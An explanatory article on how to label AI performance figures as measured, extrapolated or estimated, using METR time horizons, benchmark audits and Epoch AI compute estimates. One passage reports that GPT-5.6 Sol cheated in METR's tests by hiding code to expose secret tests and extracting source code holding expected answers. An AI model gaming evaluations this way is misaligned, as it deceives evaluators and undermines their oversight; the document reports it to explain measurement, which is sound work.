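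METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

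Even the choice of tasks can change a model's measured time horizon substantially. After the January changes, METR's figure for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, up 55%, although the model was the same. The figure for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to chance, and a smaller share to its move to different testing software. Most of the new figures are within the old confidence intervals, which are wide enough to include a doubling.

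### When the tasks run out

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because few tasks were left to show where the model would start to fail.

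Three months later, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The figure is a lower bound, so a horizon of 4 hours is unlikely, but the true value could be 20 hours or 200. A chart that plots the model as an ordinary point at 16 hours may therefore make progress look slower than it was. A much higher point taken from the fitted curve would go beyond the data, and the second of the four labelling questions would class it as extrapolated.

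GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR (2026) counts the runs in which the model cheated. METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs than in those of any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and on another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

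| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

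METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. If a table needs a single value, it should be 11.3 hours, which follows the rule METR applies to other models, but it should appear with its interval and the word "cheating". The figure of over 270 hours doesn't belong in a column of measured values, because it is far beyond the range where METR trusts its own tasks.

METR has since widened its testing. In September 2026, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of judging conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). On 20 November it published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

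According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

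Adding longer tasks should raise the 16-hour ceiling, but the human times for them are harder to measure. Paying several experts to spend weeks on every task would be very expensive, so more of the times would probably be estimated. Open-ended tasks are harder to mark, because a person or another model has to judge the result, and judges disagree. They may still be worth including. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, argues that tests with automatic marking favour clear-cut tasks, and so overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

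### Faults in the test itself

A model can also lose points because the test is wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve these 138 consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

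The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a check that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the checks required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a correct fix with a different name would fail. In another 18.8% of problems, the checks tested for features that were missing from the description.

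OpenAI deliberately audited problems that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, or 16.4% of the full set. If nobody could solve those 82 from the description alone, the highest score a model could honestly get would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so flaws in the benchmark may have caused a large share of the remaining failures.

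Some models passed faulty problems anyway, apparently because their training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI also tested models from three companies, including its own, and all of them reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Exposure to a benchmark in training, called contamination, raises scores, while faulty checks lower them. The two errors may not cancel out, and they can affect models differently, so a higher score may only mean that a model has memorized more of the benchmark.

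Other difficult tests have had similar faults. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but has since estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken. These faults matter most when scores are high. A few bad questions could account for most of the failures of a model that fails 10% of a test, but would explain little of a 60% failure rate.

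A model's score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified is a measurement even if the test is faulty, but concluding from it that the model can fix 80.9% of software bugs would be a poor inference.

### The minimum for calling a figure measured

Nearly all the results in Reuel and colleagues' database lack at least one basic setting, so a publisher who demanded every setting would have almost nothing left to call measured. The minimum should therefore be enough for a reader to know what the tester observed and which other figures are comparable:

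- The benchmark's name and version, the part of it that the tester used, and the number of questions the model actually attempted. FrontierMath scores from before and after the correction are scores on different tests.
- The exact model, its reasoning effort, and the company that hosted it if it wasn't the developer.
- The harness, by name. If the tester changed it for one model, the figure needs a note to that effect.
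- The scoring rule, including the identity of any AI grader and the treatment of failed requests and cheating.
- The number of runs, and whether the figure is their average or the best of them.
- An interval, with its confidence level, or the number of questions so that readers can calculate a rough one. If the test has run out of hard enough tasks, the figure needs the words "at least".
- The name of the tester and the date of the result. Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that five metrics had changed after publication, according to TNW.

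Most of this fits in a table row or a short note, such as "GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort, 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's Semi-Private set, Standard harness, tested by ARC Prize, September 2026, no interval published." If the tester hasn't disclosed the harness or the scoring rule, a publisher should label the figure "reported, method not disclosed" until those details are available.

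## Extrapolated figures: continuing a trend past the data

Analysts usually forecast an AI indicator by fitting a curve to past measurements and reading off the curve's value at a later date. The result depends on the measurements, the choice of curve, and the assumption that growth will continue as before.

### From a straight line to a doubling time

Many AI indicators grow by a roughly constant factor each year. On an ordinary chart this growth looks like a curve that keeps getting steeper, but the logarithm of the indicator rises in a straight line. Analysts therefore take the base-2 logarithm of each value *h* and find the line

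log₂ *h* = *a* + *bt*

that comes closest to the points, where *t* is the date in days. Each increase of 1 in log₂ *h* is a doubling, so the doubling time is *D* = 1/*b*. From a value *h*₀ on date *t*₀, the projection is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^((*t* − *t*₀)/*D*).

In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for its time horizon, each for models released since a different year. The table starts from a time horizon of 16 hours and projects 365 days ahead.

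| Models included | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.86 | 58 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.79 | 111 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.12 | 278 hours |

The formula and the starting value are the same in every row, so the almost fivefold spread comes from the choice of starting year. (For the three oldest models, METR reused results from its earlier set of tasks.)

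None of these starting years is obviously right. A long period includes more models, so one unusual model has less influence, but it also includes years when progress may have been slower. A short period is closer to the current pace but includes few models. METR's new estimates covered only 14 models, 11 of which set a record. A publisher should show the trend over at least two periods, or choose one period before seeing the results.

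The extrapolated figure also depends on the set of tasks. On METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165.3 days, which would reduce the 111 hours to 74. A later version of METR's results, charted by Poleg, gives a doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days, so it has changed much less since January than it did when METR changed the tasks. The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed with the new tasks, but has since fallen to about 188 days.

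For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity on a particular date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because growth in time horizons hasn't slowed yet. Without a slowdown in the data, tiny differences between the points produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it isn't evidence that time horizons can grow without limit.

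### What an interval leaves out

METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a projected horizon of 77 to 170 hours. The projections from the other two starting years, 58 and 278 hours, both fall outside that range because the interval doesn't include uncertainty about which starting year to use.

An uncertainty interval for the trend is narrower than one for the next model's score, because individual models scatter around the line. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, is a convenient example because its record score has risen in a nearly straight line, with no need to take logarithms. Epoch AI lists nine reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and December 2025. A line fitted to their scores rises 13.1 points a year and, extended to 9 June 2026, reaches 160.7.

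Let *n* be the number of points, *x̄* their average date, *S* the sum of (*x* − *x̄*)² over all the points, and *s* the typical scatter around the line. At a new date *x*, the standard errors are

*s*√(1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/*S*) for the fitted line, and

*s*√(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/*S*) for a future point.

The extra 1 accounts for the scatter of a single new model. With *s* at 1.14 points, the 95% interval is 158.2 to 163.1 for the line and 157.0 to 164.3 for a new record. Both intervals widen as the date gets further from the data.

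Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, scored 162.5. The projection was 1.8 points too low, over a period in which the record rose by 7.4 points. This was a fairly easy test, since the scores come from a later edition of the index, calculated after the 2026 models came out. The formulas also treat the data points as independent, although each record must be higher than the previous one.

Neither interval allows for a change in the trend. Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to ECI records from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024. Extending the slower line from that month to December 2025 would have given a figure about 12 points too low. The date of the change is uncertain even in hindsight, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

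The trend may have broken again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up research at the company. METR's best guess is that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) The estimate covers only tasks that are easy to measure, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right and the faster pace continues, projections based on earlier models will be too low.

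### Starting points that need a warning

The 16 hours in the METR example is a lower bound on Claude Mythos Preview's horizon. A projection is proportional to its starting value, so a true horizon of 40 hours would turn the projected 111 hours into 277. A good label for the projection is "111 hours if the horizon is now 16 hours and doubles every 130.8 days". "At least 111 hours" would be wrong, because progress could slow down and a lower bound on today's horizon doesn't set a minimum for future growth.

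A disputed starting value causes the same problem. METR (2026) got 11.3 or 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating. Extending each figure by a year at the same doubling time gives 78 or 491 hours.

When a test is nearly saturated, with the best models solving almost every task, choices in the analysis can also change the slope of the trend. METR (2026) examined this in March, after making a correction that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. Leaving out the publicly available tasks changed most models' horizons by 5–10%, but reduced that of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7.

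Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 346 days before Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about an hour. Going from 1 hour to 12 hours takes 3.6 doublings, or one every 97 days, while going to 7 hours 11 minutes takes 2.8 doublings, or one every 122 days. A trend line through many models would change less than this two-point comparison, but its newest points strongly affect its slope.

METR also found that doing better on short tasks could lower a model's estimated time horizon. If Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted success curve would have been steeper.

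A percentage score cannot exceed 100%. If a score rises from 60% to 80% in a year, a straight line reaches 100% the next year and 120% the year after. Analysts can avoid impossible values by extending the trend in the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Here the odds rise from 1.5 to 4, and multiplying them by the same factor each year gives scores of 91% and then 97%.

### Four figures behind one dashed line

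Charts often use the same dashed line for different kinds of figures about the future. The 111 hours above is a mechanical projection. It follows from the formula and the chosen inputs, and whoever calculated it may not expect it to come true.

A conditional forecast adds assumptions about what will drive the trend. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable AI models will have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. (Notable models include those that set records or attract many citations.) It combines six inputs, such as spending on the largest training run and the number of models released each year, and varies three of them between cases:

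| Case | Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 |

Epoch AI draws an 80% interval around each case, but the interval covers only the three inputs that stay the same across cases. The interval around the median case therefore leaves out uncertainty about investment. The median case also rests partly on judgment. Epoch AI first assumed roughly $300 billion for the largest run, then lowered that figure because the total electricity demand looked unreasonable.

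Experts can judge a probability without using a formula. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives such judgements, and Epoch AI asked 13 of its own staff for a median and an 80% range as a check on its inputs. What a forecast means depends on the exact question asked. Suppose a panel gives a 75% chance that some milestone will happen this century, and a median year of 2045 if it does. The panel's probability for 2045 or earlier is then half of 75%, or 37.5%, so a chart that labels 2045 "the year experts expect the milestone" is misleading.

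A scenario is a detailed story about one possible future. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In its fast scenario, AI systems can by late 2026 complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take people more than a year, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Forecasters may consider a scenario's particular sequence of events unlikely but still plausible enough to plan for. The AI Futures Project has since updated its forecasts, so a chart should give the date of the version it uses.

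### How past projections have fared

METR's first published trend turned out to be too slow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that time horizons doubled about every seven months, which implies 2.4-fold growth in nine months. In the nine months after publication, they grew about sixfold, according to METR (2026). The paper had warned that the trend might have sped up in 2024, but most people who quoted only "seven months" would have left out that warning.

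*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure it later revised. At 65%, progress that takes a year in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality.

Two early comparisons come from an August 2025 forum discussion, which is weaker evidence than a systematic grading. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5 had a horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success. A reader replied that the scenario's faster-than-exponential line reached 4 hours by the end of 2025, and doubted that any model would reach that by then. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours in early 2026, so the line was only months too early, although METR had changed its tasks in between.

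Another reader pointed out that the scenario needed a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that August, when the best was about 75%. Six months later the best published score was only 80.9%. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests that faulty problems may have kept honest scores below 84%, so part of the shortfall may be due to the test.

Expert judgement can also be too cautious. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's best guess for Anthropic is about 2, but its range starts at 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, so the two estimates are just compatible.

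Epoch AI tested its method for counting large models on past data. With data up to 2022, its predictions for 2024 were off by 5 models on average across four compute thresholds. With data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. An error of 5 matters much more if the true count is 6 than if it is 40. The test extended the compute trend directly, without the assumptions about investment, so it is better evidence for the basic trend than for the three cases built on it.

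These examples are too few and too different to give a typical error, but they show that an old projection is useful only if someone has kept the original version. Publishers should store each projection with its date and assumptions, and later add the observed value beside it instead of overwriting the projection.

### Projected points stay out of the data

Projected values should never be used as data for a later fit. They contain no new observations, but a statistical program will treat them as observations.

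The nine ECI records up to December 2025 gave a slope of 13.1 points a year, with a 95% interval from 10.8 to 15.3. Suppose an analyst reads four more values off the line, at the dates of the next four records, and adds them to the spreadsheet. The slope stays the same because the new points are exactly on the line, but the interval shrinks to between 12.0 and 14.2, less than half its previous width.

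The standard error of the slope is *s*/√*S*, where *s* is the residual standard deviation and *S* is the sum of the squared deviations of the dates from their mean. The added points lie exactly on the fitted line, so *s* falls from 1.14 to 0.91. They also extend the range of dates, which increases *S*. Both changes reduce the standard error, although nobody has tested another model.

Adding the four actual records from 2026 instead gives a slope of 14.2 and an interval from 12.8 to 15.6. The new slope is well inside the original interval but at the edge of the falsely narrow one. An analyst who trusted the narrow interval could have mistaken ordinary variation for a change in the trend.

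The same mistake is harder to notice when the added values describe the present. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, not from runs on METR's tasks. His inference relies on a past relationship in which each doubling of the time horizon came with a rise of about five index points. If someone added horizons inferred this way to METR's data, a new fit would seem to confirm that relationship, because the added points were calculated from it.

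The safest arrangement keeps projections in a separate column that the fitting program never reads. When a measurement arrives, it goes into the data column, and the projection stays in its own so its accuracy can be checked later.

### Extrapolating what is easy to measure

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) criticises forecasters for extending whatever trend is easiest to measure. Many want to know when AI will be able to do AI research but extrapolate computing power or time horizons instead. Fine-tuning a small language model is a convenient test task, but coordinating five projects without a clear criterion for success is closer to a researcher's job and much harder to score.

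*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates the difference by comparing horizons inferred from index scores with company data on tasks that AI systems attempted inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the company data give a horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. The inferred horizons are 33 and 41 times as long.

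Part of this gap comes from different ways of measuring a task's length. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. If this difference in familiarity accounted for a full factor of ten, gaps of 3.3 and 4.1 times would remain. With a doubling time of 130.8 days, a 3.3-fold gap corresponds to a delay of about seven months.

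The essay argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. A widening gap would be a more serious problem for forecasters than a constant one. If the gap is constant, benchmark trends have the right slope and the forecasts only need later dates. However, four months at one company is a short period on which to base a trend.

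In response to worries about its choice of tasks, METR says that time horizons in other fields show similar exponential growth from different starting levels. This is some evidence for a roughly constant gap, but those fields also have benchmarks, so it doesn't settle what happens in work that can't be scored automatically. Despite its criticism, Epoch AI accepts that extending trend lines has worked well enough to be among the best forecasting methods available.

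Epoch AI proposes a list of the tasks in AI research, modelled on O*NET, a US database that breaks jobs down into tasks. The first version has more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI has published only one round, so there is no trend to extend yet. The list can help readers see which parts of a researcher's job a rising benchmark score doesn't reflect.

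## Estimated figures: inferring what was not disclosed

Estimates of training compute are the best ones to study, because Epoch AI publishes its methods as well as its results. Analysts use similar methods to estimate the size of chip clusters, a company's total computing power and missing test scores.

### Three ways to estimate training compute

If a developer describes its hardware, analysts can calculate

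compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation.

The estimate is proportional to the assumed utilisation, so raising that from 30% to 50% increased the ImageGPT figure from 8.1 × 10²¹ to 1.35 × 10²². The assumed number format could matter more, because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format for ImageGPT because a major company trained it in 2020. If that assumption caused a fourfold error, as is possible for MedBERT, the lower ImageGPT figure would fall to about 2 × 10²¹.

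When there is enough information, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations, which avoids having to guess utilisation. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a typical language model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

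compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so Epoch AI's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

This shortcut is less accurate for small models. Epoch AI also counted the operations layer by layer for the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and got 6.97 × 10¹⁸. With 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, over a third more. Most of the excess comes from the tables that convert words into numbers, which hold many parameters but need almost no arithmetic.

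For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula should include only the active parameters. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion per token, entering the full trillion would make the estimate 20 times too high.

Many developers disclose neither the hardware nor the model's size. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates the model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to models with known compute and uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

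Newer models tend to get better scores from the same compute, so the method would overestimate their compute if it compared them with inefficient older ones. Epoch AI therefore used only comparison models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra compute when answering.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, when the true value was 7.9 × 10²⁴. The estimate was less than double the true value, but the two are on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

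### GPT-4 and the European threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which gives its developer extra duties. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) warns that regulators who underestimate how many models this covers may not have enough capacity to enforce their rules. Its median forecast is 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306.

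The outside estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵, twice the threshold. The table applies each of Epoch AI's three confidence bands to that estimate. The last column assumes that errors in the logarithm of the estimate follow a bell curve.

| Band | 90% range for GPT-4 | Chance of being below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, within 3 times | 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 15% |
| Likely, within 10 times | 2.0 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 31% |
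| Speculative, within 31 times | 6.5 × 10²³ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 37% |

All three ranges include the threshold, so the choice of label changes the odds but can't settle which side GPT-4 is on.

Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-4 differently on different pages. Its methods documentation uses GPT-4 as the example of a "Speculative" estimate, because Epoch AI inferred the hardware and training time from secondhand reports. Its list of models above 10²⁵ operations labels GPT-4 "Low-precision" and uses "Speculative" for others, such as Claude Opus 4. The list gives no error band for "Low-precision", but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has the same label, Epoch AI gives a range of only about a factor of three either way.

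The Speculative band looks too wide for GPT-4. Its upper end is above the 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, which xAI released about two years later. If GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, the figure Lee (2025) uses in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, training time can't account for much of the uncertainty. A band for a whole category has to cover its worst-documented models, so a range calculated for the individual model is better when one exists.

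The number of models above the threshold is an estimate too. Epoch AI counts 33 in a list that runs to mid-2025, but six of them have values between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, so a small error could put them below the threshold. It names another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out.

### Estimates that confirm their own assumptions

Epoch AI inferred the figure listed for Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, from the model's benchmark scores. If a researcher uses this value to study how compute affects benchmark scores, the model will fall close to the expected curve because Epoch AI used that curve to estimate its compute.

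A study of efficiency would have a similar problem, because the method assumes that Anthropic's models are about as efficient as the comparison models. If Anthropic had found a way to get the same scores with half the compute, the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had no advantage.

Analysts can filter these models out with Epoch AI's estimation-method field, but some entries combine several kinds of evidence. The estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, for example, uses both benchmark scores and hardware details. Analysts should exclude such mixed entries too, or recalculate them without the benchmark scores.

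Excluding models whose developers disclosed too little removes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, among others. The remaining sample is therefore less representative of the leading models, and a relationship found in it may not hold for them. The models that remain are also easier to study by other methods, because their developers publish their size and training data.

### How errors combine

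Most of these estimates multiply several uncertain numbers. Logarithms make the combined error easier to calculate, because they turn multiplication into addition:

log(*a* × *b* × *c*) = log *a* + log *b* + log *c*.

If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped in logarithms, their squares add. Let *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ be the factors by which each input could be too high or too low, all at the same confidence level. The combined factor *F* is then given by

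(ln *F*)² = (ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)² + (ln *f*₃)².

Epoch AI used three uncertain inputs to estimate the cost of a large OpenAI training run. It gave each input a low and a high value, the 10th and 90th percentiles, which form an 80% interval. Each midpoint below is the geometric mean of the two values. Multiplying the midpoint by the factor gives the high value, and dividing by it gives the low value.

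| Input | Low | High | Midpoint | Factor | (ln *f*)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,200 | 1.58 | 0.210 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 | 122 | 1.35 | 0.092 |
| Cost per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 | 1.41 | 0.120 |

Multiplying the midpoints together, and by 24 hours per day, gives a cost of about $390 million. The last column adds up to 0.422, whose square root is 0.65, and e^0.65 is about 1.9. Dividing and multiplying the cost by this factor gives an 80% interval of about $205 million to $750 million.

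Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the three high values gives $1.19 billion. That range is too wide for an 80% interval, but counting only the largest error would give a range that is too narrow. Cluster size contributes half of the total in the last column, so better satellite images would help more than better price data. If analysts knew the number of chips exactly, the factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

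The weakest assumption is often that the errors in the inputs are independent. If the number of chips and the length of the run both come from one mistaken news report, both could be wrong in the same direction, and the true range would be wider. If a larger cluster would have let OpenAI finish sooner, the errors would partly cancel and the range would be narrower.

### Chip clusters and whole companies

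To estimate a cluster's peak power, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by each chip's rated power, by 1.82 for other server equipment, and by an allowance for cooling and other losses in the building. For 100,000 H100s at 700 watts each and an allowance of 1.14, this gives 145 megawatts.

Analysts who know only the power can reverse the calculation, but they also need to know the type of chip. Based on the chip figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the same 145 megawatts could instead run about 70,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which would have the computing power of about 176,000 H100s. Guessing the wrong chip would therefore change the estimate of computing power by a factor of almost 1.8, even if the power figure was exact. Epoch AI lowers a cluster's "Certainty" rating when it has to infer details like this.

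Estimates of whole companies use the same conversion. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, and expected 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures cover only computing equipment, but gives a 10% chance that they include cooling and other building power, in which case the equipment's capacity would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch AI infers OpenAI's mix of chips from Nvidia's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and use. Its estimate for the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

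As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and the rental price of chips. This gave 1.64 million, 6% lower than the estimate from power. The two methods differed much more for the end of 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

The 2025 agreement is good evidence because the two methods start from different data, but it can't reveal anything that both datasets omit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) presumes that neither figure includes the computers Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which might add around 25%.

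The estimate for Anthropic, 1.19 million H100-equivalents, starts from a less reliable source. It is based mainly on a memo to OpenAI's investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI had an interest in how its rival looked to those investors, so Epoch AI allows for a wider error. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year might explain why the gap in spending was larger than the gap in capacity.

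Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) ranks five laboratories by their computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI first and Google DeepMind second. It estimates DeepMind's computing power at 1.58 million H100-equivalents, but the interval runs from 1.01 to 2.55 million because Google doesn't disclose how much of its computing goes to DeepMind. If the errors in the two laboratories' estimates are independent, OpenAI has only about a 60% chance of being ahead. A chart showing only the medians would make OpenAI's lead look much more certain.

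### Test scores filled in by a model

Benchmark tables can contain estimates too. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. It gave the model a score of 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult cybersecurity challenges. According to a footnote, CAISI imputed this score from a subset of the tasks, using a method inspired by item response theory.

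Item response theory comes from research on exams for people. In the version that CAISI describes, each AI model has an ability *θ* and each task has a difficulty *δ*. The chance of success is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 27% when the task is 1 unit harder, and 12% when it is 2 units harder. Results from many models on the same tasks give the difficulty of each task, and a model's results on the tasks it attempted give its ability. The formula then predicts its chance of success on the tasks it did not attempt.

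Suppose a model attempts 200 of the 285 tasks and solves 64. If the formula predicts an average success rate of 30% on the remaining 85, the expected total is 89.5 tasks, or 31.4%. An error of 10 points in that prediction would change the overall score by only about 3 points. CAISI doesn't give the size of its subset, so readers can't make this calculation for the 32% figure.

In the same table, GPT-5.4 mini also scores 32% on this benchmark, with no footnote. The two models look tied, but one score is measured and the other is partly predicted.

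The formula also assumes that a single ability explains a model's results in every subject. If CAISI used one ability level from all five subjects to fill in the missing tasks, the imputed score would be biased towards DeepSeek V4 Pro's general level. The tasks the model attempted are, alone, a better guide to whether it is unusually weak or strong at cybersecurity.

### When an estimate is better than a disclosed figure

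A disclosed figure can be accurate without measuring what the reader wants to know. By OpenAI's own figures, its power capacity grew 9.5-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. The estimate is the better measure of how much more computing OpenAI could do, even though the power figures came from the company.

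Similarly, the disclosed cost of a final training run is a poor guide to a laboratory's research budget. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for less than half of research computing at all three companies it compared, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The term "training compute" can also be ambiguous. Epoch AI points out that when a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it isn't clear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

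Disclosures can also conflict with other evidence. The AI company Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. With Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, this gives 8.4 × 10²⁴. But Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ for its previous model, Inflection-2, and Inflection-2.5 performed better on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore assumed Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 and listed it at 1.0 × 10²⁵.

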